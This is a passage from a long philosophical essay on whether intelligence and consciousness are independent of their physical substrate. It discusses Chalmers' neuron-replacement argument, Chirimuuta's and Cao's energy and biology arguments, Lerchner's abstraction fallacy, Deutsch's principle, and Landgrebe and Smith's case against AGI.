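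This is the medium independence that Haugeland later attributed to all formal systems. Chess is the same game whether the pieces are wood or ivory. Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* quotes Haugeland's suggestion that one could play it with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters on sixty-four rooftops. Billiards is not medium independent, because the size, shape and texture of the balls affect the game. Haugeland suggested, only as a possibility, that a computer mind could be as genuine a mind as helicopter chess is genuine chess. That depends on whether thinking is more like chess or billiards.

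Much intellectual work, like chess, doesn't depend on the material used to do it. A proof is equally valid in ink or in computer memory. Even billiards includes some work of this kind, because a player has to choose which ball to hit and at what angle, and could write the answer down. Politics is harder to compare with chess. Haugeland pointed out that it isn't self-contained, since almost anything might turn out to be relevant. That makes politics difficult for a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's material is the problem, because computers forecast the weather, which isn't self-contained either.

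An answer is the same whether someone speaks it, prints it or moves a chess piece. Cao objects that this doesn't show that the process behind the answer could take place in another material. This is a fair objection to the claim that a computer could have the same mental processes as a person. It matters less for intelligence, because a machine that reaches the answers by a different process still does the task.

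Cao's doubts concern the whole collection of processes in a normal brain. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and what silicon computers can now do, from translation to the proofs of 2026, justifies the optimism. The weak form of substrate independence is therefore no longer speculative for many intellectual abilities taken one at a time. Whether one silicon system could have all of them remains open.

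### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for the strong form is a thought experiment in which a brain is gradually turned into silicon. Chalmers (1995) uses it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to defend the principle that systems with the same functional organisation, specified in enough detail, have the same kind of conscious experience. A specification of this organisation lists how many parts a system has, what states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and outside inputs.

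1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same organisation as a person has no experience at all.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs as the neuron for the same inputs. Tiny converters turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back again.
3. Replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals, so the converters between them are no longer necessary.
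4. Continue until there are no neurons left. Since each chip does what its neuron did, the person's behaviour stays the same throughout.
5. The person had experiences at the start but, given line 1, has none at the end. So experience either vanished at one replacement or faded gradually.
6. Both are implausible, so line 1 is probably false.

If experience vanished at one replacement, swapping that single neuron back and forth could turn a person's whole visual experience on and off. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the replacements, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only a faint version of it. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a faint pink. He is attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences.

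Chalmers adds a second case, in which a surgeon installs a silicon copy of one small part of the brain next to the original, with a switch between them. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch while the person looked straight at an apple might change its color from red to blue and back in their experience, but they would not notice.

Searle suggested that the person might notice. They would want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain could support this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done otherwise, and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips hold the belief. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a change of belief requires a change in what the brain does.

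However, Joe's testimony can't help anyone choose between the competing views, because the chips guarantee that he will say he sees bright red, whatever he sees. Chalmers says the switching experiment would be pointless, since we already know the person would report no change, but he also says the result would be hard to dispute seriously. The argument relies on how unlikely it is that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. That is a reason to doubt that experience would fade, but, as Chalmers accepts, it isn't a proof.

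For intelligence, the argument can stop at line 4. If the chips exist, the finished silicon brain can do every intellectual task that the person could, whether or not experience faded along the way. But line 4 follows only because line 2 assumes chips that do everything a neuron does, and the thought experiment gives no reason to believe that anyone could make them. Chalmers writes that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, a silicon copy of the brain's organisation is impossible, and silicon is irrelevant to his principle. He thought there was little evidence of such a limit and saw no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle, given that people already have artificial arms and legs.

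### Whether only a neuron can replace a neuron

Cao thinks the chips may be impossible, because a neuron does much more than receive and send electrical pulses. Nitric oxide, for example, passes through cell membranes and affects the machinery inside nearby cells. A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond later, so a replacement that matched it at one moment would soon behave differently. To keep matching, it would have to release and absorb the right chemicals, alter its connections as the neuron would have, and respond to the blood supply and neighbouring cells. Something that did all this might have to be nearly a neuron.

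Pober and Schwitzgebel find this convincing, even though they believe consciousness can exist in other materials. They conclude that the replacement argument fails because an exact substitute for a neuron probably has to be another biological neuron. They add that this rules out only a very exact copy of human functioning, not minds that work differently.

No two people have brains that match neuron for neuron, yet millions of people can do algebra, so the ability doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of neurons. A rough substitute can also be good enough. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes, in place of several thousand sensory cells, and many users can follow a conversation. So a silicon system would only have to reproduce as much of what a neuron does as the tasks require. A critic can fairly answer that nobody knows how much that is, and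 that in both examples living neurons still do most of the processing.

### Minds made of people, pipes and stones

Anyone who accepts the strong form has to accept that some strange systems would have minds. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to work like a brain. China has about 1.4 billion people and a brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each person would stand in for roughly sixty neurons. Block thought it bizarre that this would create a group mind, and Searle said the same about water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre that a mass of neurons should be conscious, and yet it is. It is much less bizarre to suppose only that the population could do intellectual work. A large group of clerks with the right instructions can calculate a table of logarithms, even though each clerk calculates only a small part of it.

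A more serious problem is that "the right organisation" may be too easy to have. In 1988 Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, argued that every ordinary physical object can count as running any finite-state machine if we can freely choose which of its physical states stand for which machine states. A stone that warms during the morning could count as a turnstile if we called its cool state "locked" and its warm state "unlocked", and by the same method it could have the organisation of a person.

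Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer that organisation must consist of real causes and effects, not labels. A coin unlocks a turnstile but does nothing to a stone, however anyone labels the stone's states. This reply lets the strong form avoid an absurd result but makes it more demanding, because a computer would need parts that affect one another in the right way, not just states that an engineer can match with a brain's. Ma and Kanai also hold that equal outputs aren't enough for consciousness, because a table listing a response to every input could give the same outputs as a brain without having anything like the brain's internal organisation.

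### Calculation and experience

Opponents of substrate independence can accept that a sum done on a chip is still a sum but deny that the same is true of experience. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes a view on which a computer might have the broad abilities and behaviour of a conscious animal but still lack experience, because experience requires some fine-grained process that the computer's material can't support. On one reading, this is Searle's view.

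People who hold this view might still doubt that a computer could match human performance, because they think some intellectual tasks require experience. Perhaps nobody can write well about grief without having felt it. If so, a machine without that experience would write about grief less well than people do, and readers could in principle discover this by comparing their work. If the machine's writing were just as good, the task would not require experience.

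For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. One question was how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%.

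The participants' median confidence was 88% for brain simulations but 70% for machine learning systems such as language models. This fits the reasons they gave, since many linked experience to functional organisation, and a brain simulation is the system most likely to share the brain's.

The survey is better evidence of what this group believed than of what is true. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds, and they warn that people who consider such minds likely or important were probably overrepresented. Some participants cited the gradual replacement argument as a reason for their answers, so those answers aren't independent support for it. Philosophers of mind seem to be more divided. In a 2020 survey, about 36% of them accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than any other view.

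Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that a conscious computer would come before artificial general intelligence, which they defined as an AI system that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5%. Most of these specialists were confident that computers could in principle be conscious, but expected them to match people at nearly all paid work first.

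## The case that living matter is needed

Some philosophers doubt that silicon could ever do everything that living cells do. They argue that a brain's abilities depend on so many details of its chemistry that nobody could feasibly reproduce them in a very different material. They don't usually claim that cells have a mysterious extra power.

The most developed version of this argument is about energy. Chirimuuta cites estimates that a human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large high-performance computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because such a cluster also does much work that no brain could do. Still, brains need remarkably little power, and she thinks this is because they use properties of living cells that digital computers are designed not to rely on.

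### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta finds the usual notion of medium independence unhelpful for brains because it ignores the resources needed to implement the same system in another medium. She writes that even if a brain implements a formal system, no alternative version is foreseeable if it would take "a data centre the size of Asia".

She proposes a stricter test. A system's abilities are practically medium independent if some formal description of the system meets two conditions.

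1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the abilities that researchers have observed in the system.

If no description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium dependent. The difference between inorganic chemistry and living cells counts as fundamental. For brains, Chirimuuta considers only cognitive abilities, so a replacement wouldn't have to maintain cell membranes as neurons do.

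Either condition is easier to meet alone than together, as her main examples show.

| What is described, and how | Feasible in a very different material? | Accounts for all known abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| A digital computer, by the formal system it implements | Yes | Yes |
| A brain area, as a network of simple electrical units | Yes | No |
| A brain area, with its molecular signals included | No | Possibly |

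Artificial neural networks, the middle case, leave out the chemical processes that change the connections between neurons, and they learn at very different rates from animals. Adding the chemistry might fix this, but simulating it is so demanding that, according to Chirimuuta, nobody could feasibly do it even for the circuit behind one cognitive task.

An intermediate description might be detailed enough to capture what matters and simple enough to run. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists disagree about this and mentions an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She next argues that a good simple description of the whole brain is unlikely to exist.

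### Why brains are cheap to run

The resource argument starts from the large amount of energy that nervous systems need. The human brain uses about 20% of a resting body's energy, and food was scarce for most of our ancestors.

1. Brains give animals an advantage but use a lot of energy, so natural selection favoured brains that process information cheaply.
2. The cheapest way to process information is to use as many of a material's own properties as possible.
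3. The more a system relies on the particular properties of its material, the harder it is to reproduce in a different one.
4. So brains are probably practically medium dependent.

A forearm used as a signalling device illustrates lines 2 and 3. An analogue code that uses every distinguishable angle gets about seven bits from the arm, while a digital code of up and down gets only one. But the analogue code is harder to transfer to another device. A candle can replace the arm in the digital code by being lit or unlit, but it can't in the analogue code because it has no elbow to bend to different angles.

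Digital computers also use energy to stop physical properties that don't represent data from interfering with those that do. In a chip, one range of voltages counts as 0 and another as 1. The chip's temperature doesn't represent anything, but too much heat could push a voltage out of its range, so engineers add fans. *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier commentary by Chirimuuta, gives this as an example of the resources that medium independence requires.

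Engineers accept the inefficiency of digital computing because it gives them precision and flexibility. In 1998 Rahul Sarpeshkar compared analogue and digital computing and found that analogue systems can in principle use far less energy and fewer parts, but that digital ones are much less affected by noise. Digital computers are also programmable. The same laptop can play chess or calculate wages because its programs don't depend on the details of its hardware. Nobody has to reprogram an animal from outside, so there was no selective pressure to keep a brain's functions separate from its material.

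This argument fits what the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin found about signalling in the brain. Most of it consists of chemical reactions that act over short distances and use little energy. Neurons use electrical pulses, which take more energy, when a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

Line 2 is plausible, but line 3 is not enough to establish the conclusion. A brain could rely heavily on its chemistry and still keep some abilities when that chemistry is different. The molecules in a brain change from hour to hour, yet someone who can do long division on Monday can usually do it on Tuesday. The resource argument gives reason to expect that much of the chemistry matters, but not that all of it matters for every task.

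### Fuel that is also a signal

Cao provides much of the biological evidence. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that evolution has made the brain's metabolism, the chemistry that keeps it alive, inseparable from its information processing. For example, cells use the molecule ATP both as fuel and to signal to one another. One of its breakdown products, adenosine, builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking adenosine receptors. A replacement brain that ran on electricity would not burn ATP, so it would need another way to produce these effects.

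Cells other than neurons are also involved. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and researchers have found that astrocytes directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. Scientists long paid less attention to such cells because they don't fire electrical pulses, which are easier to record than chemical signals.

Cao also points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computing. A computer can do it, but if every step takes vastly more resources than the original, simulating enough steps may be physically impossible in the time and space available.

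Cao is still a functionalist, but objects that what a brain does leaves very little choice about what it can be made of. In Cao's example, a brain's greyish pink colour isn't part of its function, but perhaps no set of materials that looks green could do everything a brain does. A green brain would then be physically impossible. Similarly, an exact functional copy of a brain might need carbon chemistry even if that chemistry isn't what makes it intelligent.

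### Thagard and the price of a calculation

Chirimuuta credits the philosopher Paul Thagard with an earlier argument from energy. In 2022, Thagard argued that real information processing depends on energy and energy depends on the material a system is made of, so information processing depends on the material too. He admitted that this isn't strictly valid, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C in any way that matters. For example, the cost of a train journey depends on the engine, but diesel and electric trains can reach the same station.

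Thagard's point about speed is stronger. An animal that takes an hour to recognise a predator doesn't have the ability in any useful sense. So time and energy help determine what a system can do, and proofs about idealised computers leave both out. Thagard thought engineers would have to find ways to duplicate or work around what emotion, imagery and conscious experience contribute to human thought, but he did not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible.

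The energy gap also depends on how engineers use silicon. Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need about half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, as much as a nuclear power station might produce. But neuromorphic chips, whose parts work more like neurons, can use far less. IBM's TrueNorth chip ran a million artificial neurons on about 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion of them would use about 6 kilowatts. These neurons are extremely simple and have far fewer connections than real ones, so the system would not be equivalent to a brain. Still, the figure suggests that a large part of the gap comes from the design of conventional computers and not from silicon itself.

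### Whether computation can depend on its material

Many philosophers reject the claim that the brain's computations depend on its chemistry. As *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes their reasoning, all computation is medium independent, so if the brain computes, its computations are too. Digestion is not medium independent, because a stomach has to break down actual food.

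The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes medium independence from merely having several possible materials. A mousetrap can be wood, steel or plastic, but it has to be rigid enough to hold a mouse. He thinks computation requires only that its parts can be in enough different states and affect one another in the right way. He and Neal Anderson also argue that artificial networks can carry out computations similar enough to the brain's for each to help explain the other.

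Zoe Drayson defends medium independence against the evidence from brain chemistry. She grants that the properties of neural tissue, such as its ability to conduct electricity, affect how it processes information. But computer chips also depend on conducting electricity, she argues, and nobody concludes from this that only chips could do the same calculations.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a computation is tied to a material whenever the material affects how it runs. Chirimuuta responds that this answer assumes the brain implements a formal system. Engineers built digital computers to do that, but brains evolved without any such plan.

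Williams distinguishes two meanings of "abstract", which helps explain the disagreement. Something can be abstract because it is a mathematical object, like a Turing machine. A description can also be abstract because it leaves things out, like a sketch of an engine without its bolts. The sketch may be accurate and useful, but it doesn't show that the engine would run without bolts. Chirimuuta thinks computational models of the brain are abstract in the second way, and that philosophers have mistaken them for discoveries of a formal system inside the brain.

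However, settling whether the brain computes would not settle whether machines can match human intelligence. If the brain does compute, reproducing its computations in silicon might still take too many resources, which is why Chirimuuta's argument doesn't assume either answer. If the brain doesn't compute, computers might still do its intellectual work, just as they can calculate where a river will flood even though the river calculates nothing.

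### Reaching the same abilities by another route

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware. She means a system that has the full set of integrated human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms. She allows that artificial networks may have, or may come to have, an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence.

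A complete substitute for a brain would have to reproduce the way people lose concentration as adenosine builds up. Matching human intelligence, in the sense of being able to do every intellectual task, doesn't require this. For example, a machine doesn't need to get sleepy to do algebra.

It could also do the algebra in a different way. A pendulum clock keeps time because a weight on a rod of a given length swings at a steady rate, and a quartz watch because a crystal vibrates at a steady rate when a voltage is applied. Each relies on special properties of its parts. Nobody could make a working pendulum clock out of the contents of a quartz watch, but both tell the time. Silicon also has special properties that engineers can use. Chirimuuta herself suggests that today's deep-learning systems may be medium dependent in practice, because only specialised chips can feasibly run them.

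The AI systems that wrote the proofs of 2026 had no neurotransmitters or astrocytes, so the proofs show how much this other route can achieve, but they don't prove that it can match all of human intelligence. Chirimuuta's paper is about the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency, and a proof tests only a little of that. Current models' failures at easy visual tasks are consistent with her view that electrical networks capture only a small part of what brains do, but also with more ordinary explanations, such as poor training data or poor image input methods. Extending her argument to intellectual tasks would require naming a task that needs the missing chemistry and explaining why no other process could do it, which she doesn't attempt.

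High cost doesn't make a machine impossible either. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 2-megawatt cluster costs $200 an hour. Half a gigawatt would cost $50,000 an hour, and a government might pay that for a machine that did enough valuable work. Chirimuuta accepts that these costs differ from demands so vast that they would make a computation physically impossible. She says that more work could show which applies to simulating the brain's chemistry, and whether analogue or quantum computers would need less energy. Until someone produces those estimates, her argument supports a claim about what people can probably afford, not about what the laws of nature allow.

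One could make energy count directly by redefining intelligence. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, measures it by how much goal-directed work a system does for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. On that measure, a wasteful machine could do everything a person does and still be less intelligent. But the measure is meant to apply to any material, so it wouldn't limit intelligence to living things.

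### Arguments about consciousness

Other arguments for living matter concern conscious experience. They imply a limit on what machines can do only if some intellectual tasks require such experience, and most people who make these arguments don't claim this.

Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. This is a form of biological naturalism, the view that experience depends on the biology of living things. Its supporters often point to feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, which help an animal keep its body working. A computer has no body to keep alive. But Seth also writes that current AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways", and expects them to get smarter. If he is right, a machine could match people at every intellectual task without feeling anything.

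Milinkovic and Aru, who call their position biological computationalism, agree that the brain computes but deny that its computing can be separated from its tissue. On a laptop, people can change the program without changing the chip. In a brain, they argue, discrete electrical pulses combine with continuously varying chemistry, and molecular events affect the activity of whole regions and vice versa. The brain therefore has no separate program that someone could copy onto a chip. This is a serious objection to uploading minds, but it doesn't rule out writing or training a different program that does the same intellectual work.

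### Roles and realisers

Ned Block, who imagined the population of China organised like a brain, has more recently distinguished computational roles from their biological realisers. A role is the job a state does, and a realiser is the physical thing that does it. An alarm clock's role is to make a noise at a set time, and its realiser could be a spring and bell or a circuit and loudspeaker.

Block points out that the answer in some of the hardest cases depends on whether roles or realisers matter for consciousness. If roles matter, an advanced AI system is a better candidate than a simple animal, because its computing may be closer to ours. If realisers matter, the animal is the better candidate, because its nerve cells are much more like ours. He doesn't claim to have settled which matters, but he thinks people have neglected the possibility that experience needs particular biological realisers.

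The choice is easier for intellectual work. Someone who has to get up at seven needs a clock that rings on time, whatever is inside it. Similarly, an employer who wants a contract translated needs a system that fills the role, and can check whether it does by reading the translation. Even if experience needs a biological realiser, a further argument would be needed to show that translation does too.

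### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that no computer program, however complicated, could produce experience. He works at Google DeepMind but has said that the findings don't reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). His argument has four main steps.

1. A computer contains only physical events, such as changes in voltage.
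2. These events count as a computation only if someone assigns them to a set of symbols.
3. Only a being that already has experiences can do this.
4. So computation depends on experience and cannot be what produces it.

The "abstraction fallacy" is the mistake of treating the computation as part of the machine's physics. Lerchner gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series can be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, depending on the key used to interpret it, and nothing in the voltages makes one key correct.

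Ross reached a similar point with addition and quaddition, but he inferred that human thought can't be wholly physical. Lerchner thinks that experience is physical and depends on what an organism is made of and how its metabolism works. Simulated photosynthesis produces no glucose, and he believes a simulated brain would likewise produce no experience.

A functionalist can accept that people choose the symbols and still resist the conclusion. Changing the key from melody to share prices doesn't change which parts of the device affect which others, and Ma and Kanai think this real causal organisation is what matters. Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of any pain. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. If pain can be a cause in a brain because it consists of physical events there, the argument about symbols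 doesn't explain why it couldn't consist of physical events in a chip. Lerchner answers that the brain's metabolism makes the difference, which may be true but is a separate claim.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner and trace his argument back to Searle and others. They consider the reply that computation is a real property of mechanisms and needs no interpreter, and answer that an observer still has to choose where a mechanism begins and ends and which of its states count, because the physical facts don't determine either. A functionalist can still drop the word "computation" and talk only about causes and effects.

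None of this limits what a machine can do. Lerchner expects artificial general intelligence to be a powerful "non-sentient tool". But he thinks that having a concept such as "red" requires having experienced red, so in his view a computer could use the word perfectly and still lack the concept. If he is right and intelligence requires concepts, such a computer isn't intelligent, but its answers would be no worse for that.

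### McClelland's agnosticism

The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks that neither side has enough evidence about conscious machines. Scientists have learned about consciousness by studying living organisms, above all people. In people, the organisation and the biology always occur together, so finding that some brain activity accompanies experience doesn't show which of the two is responsible. The evidence can support careful conclusions about other animals, which resemble us in both respects. A computer might share the organisation but not the biology, so McClelland argues that we don't know whether it could be conscious.

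Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, are also agnostic, but they try to measure how much the answer depends on each assumption. They combine a person's confidence in rival theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. The probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories a person favoured and how they read the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and isn't a measurement of the probability itself.

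McClelland's reasons for agnosticism don't carry over to intelligence in the sense of performance. A proof checker can test whether a machine has proved a theorem, so nobody has to infer the answer from human biology. Consciousness and intelligence might still be connected in practice. Chandaria and colleagues treat them as separable in principle but think many of the features that theories associate with consciousness are also useful for general intelligence. If so, engineers who aim only for ability may build systems that are better candidates for consciousness, though this wouldn't mean that the ability requires consciousness.

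### Artefacts made of living matter

If the critics are right that a full match for human intelligence needs living matter, digital computers will fall short. The reply from shared matter would still hold, because builders could use living matter, but it would be wrong to infer from it that silicon must be able to think. Chirimuuta nearly reaches this conclusion when she writes that synthetic biology and artificial life are the only feasible path to human-like general intelligence. She thinks the technical challenges cannot realistically be met at present, and today's living-neuron computers are very far from overcoming them.

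This doesn't support the argument from finitude, because an artificial organism would also be created but wouldn't have the computer's defect.

No organism starts itself, and an egg assembled by chemists could begin to maintain itself just as a natural one does. These points count against a defender who argues that nothing people make could be alive because living things make themselves.

Self-maintenance may not require a cell. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the physical conditions of self-maintenance in dusty plasmas, which are electrically charged gases containing fine grains. The grains can form spiral strings that channel the flow of charged particles around them, and that flow holds the strings together. If the flow stops, the strings fall apart at once, whereas someone can pause a computer simulation of them and resume it a year later. Hinrichs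 and colleagues think this precariousness, which living things share, is one of the physical conditions for having anything at stake.

They don't claim that the plasmas are alive. In the laboratory, the strings depend on an external power supply, and they don't think or have anything like genes to pass on. But if the biological critics are right that computers lack self-maintenance, the plasmas are some evidence that matter can begin to maintain itself without being made of cells.

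## Whether a brain can be modelled on a computer

Many physicalists think a digital computer could match human intelligence because it could calculate everything a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith, who reject this argument, set it out roughly as follows.

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to the laws of physics.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as precisely as anyone likes.
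4. So a universal computer can simulate a human brain.

This argument would support the possibility of human-level intelligence in digital computers, as the reply from shared matter does for artefacts made of cells. A simulated brain does not burn sugar, but an accurate simulation connected to a camera and a loudspeaker would give the same answers as the original person. Searle would deny that it understood those answers, but it could still do the person's intellectual work.

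### Deutsch's principle

Line 3 comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Turing's claim for his universal machine, like a similar one by the logician Alonzo Church, was about procedures that a person could follow by rule. Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) turned this into a claim about physics, that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This claim is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

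In Deutsch's definition, a computer perfectly simulates a system if the right program would make the two indistinguishable in any experiment. Someone who prepared both in the same way and made the same measurements would get each result with the same probability. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, and if that change depends only on a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write down.

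A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics. A classical pendulum can start at any angle, including one whose decimals go on for ever without a pattern, and nobody can enter such an angle into a computer exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can compute only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, but it can do some tasks faster.

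Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, discusses the idea that a quantum computer could simulate physical systems efficiently and as closely as anyone likes, but not perfectly. An approximation would be enough for a brain, which is noisy anyway. An ordinary computer could in principle do the same, but perhaps far too slowly, because a full description of just 300 qubits can require 2<sup>300</sup> numbers.

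Deutsch regarded his principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because that would require checking infinitely many programs to show that none of them simulates a given system. But a well-tested theory might contradict it. Deutsch's example was a theory that predicted a device able to tell, within a set time, whether any given program will ever stop. He thought such a device was logically possible. He also held that people can do arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

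Penrose later proposed that the brain uses quantum collapses that follow a non-computable rule, which would contradict Deutsch's principle. If he is right, line 3 is false, and the argument fails for brains in particular.

Deutsch has since said that the principle was a guess until the 1980s, "when I proved it using the quantum theory of computation" (quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*). In his 1985 paper, he argued that the principle was compatible with quantum theory, which is weaker than showing that nature obeys it. Thirty years later, Nielsen wrote that nobody had yet derived even the modest version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists don't know all the laws. John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate some simplified relatives of the Standard Model, the best theory of particles,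 but not the Standard Model itself, and Einstein's theory of gravity was a harder case.

These gaps matter more for black holes than for brains. The chemistry of neurons depends on electricity and ordinary quantum mechanics, which physicists understand well. So line 3 is a conjecture, but it is reasonable to apply it to the brain unless Penrose is right.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no engineer will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a person, or even of a crow. Their argument is about mathematics. They are materialists, who believe that thoughts are physical events and that everything obeys the laws of physics.

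1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts exchange energy with their surroundings and the ways they affect one another can change. A clock may have hundreds of parts, but it isn't complex in this sense, because each part keeps the same job and one set of equations describes them all. Their favourite example of a complex system is conversation. A remark about the weather can lead to a quarrel or a proposal of marriage, and each reply changes what the next remark will mean.

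When Landgrebe and Smith call artificial general intelligence impossible, they mainly mean that mathematics rules it out, as it rules out a program that decides whether any given program will stop. They distinguish this from what present technology can't do and from what would break a law of physics, though they also compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They think any new mathematics that could overcome the problem would have to go further than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance would ever come.

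### A gamble that pays only on average

The formal part of the argument centres on a property called non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because a thousand rolls by one person will average about 3.5, and so will one roll each by a thousand people.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, depending on the flip of a fair coin. A player who starts with £100 and plays two rounds has four equally likely outcomes.

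| First round | Second round | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | £225 |
| Win | Lose | £90 |
| Lose | Win | £90 |
| Lose | Lose | £36 |

The average is £110.25, up 5% a round, but three of the four players have lost money. A player who wins as often as they lose loses about 5% of their wealth in a typical round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, the average is about £13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. About 86% of players have less than they started with, and a few very lucky ones pull up the average.

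Landgrebe and Smith believe that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, and that this undermines machine learning. Training reduces a program's errors on past examples. Good results carry over to new cases if these come from the same distribution as the old ones, but there is no guarantee that they will if the process that produces the cases has changed.

However, the gamble is easy to model even though it is non-ergodic. A short program can simulate it and give the correct odds of every result. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such regularity. But the gamble still shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, so they need separate evidence that brains and conversations have too few recurring patterns for a computer to learn.

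The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a program will fail. People also learn from a past that may not resemble the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they think the brain is wholly physical, they accept that some arrangement of matter can do this, but they still have to show that no program can.

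Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive about a theorem that defenders of neural networks sometimes cite. According to the theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. As they point out, this shows only that suitable connection strengths exist, and training might never produce them. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation may keep changing.

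### The starting state of a brain

Landgrebe and Smith's main answer to the physicalist argument is that nobody could give a computer the equations and starting state it would need to calculate what a brain will do. These would have to cover about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, together with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody has any way to make the measurements, and even at one byte per particle, the description would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte disks. A full quantum description could be enormously larger.

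This is a very good reason not to try to build an intelligent machine by recording every particle in someone's head, but it isn't a reason to reject the physicalist's conclusion, which is about what is possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. They write that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, because they claim only that people can't obtain the models in practice. The argument from finitude depends on a stronger claim, so their view gives it little support.

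They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment. But people can't predict that either. A simulation of a chess player's brain, connected to a camera, would only have to respond to a surprising move as well as the player would, not foresee it.

### Whether the model has to be perfect

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the book claims a mathematical impossibility without giving a mathematical proof. To prove that no program solves the halting problem, Turing assumed that one does and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead examine the known methods of modelling and argue that each fails for complex systems. At most, this shows that nobody now knows how to model such systems.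 Rapaport also found that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

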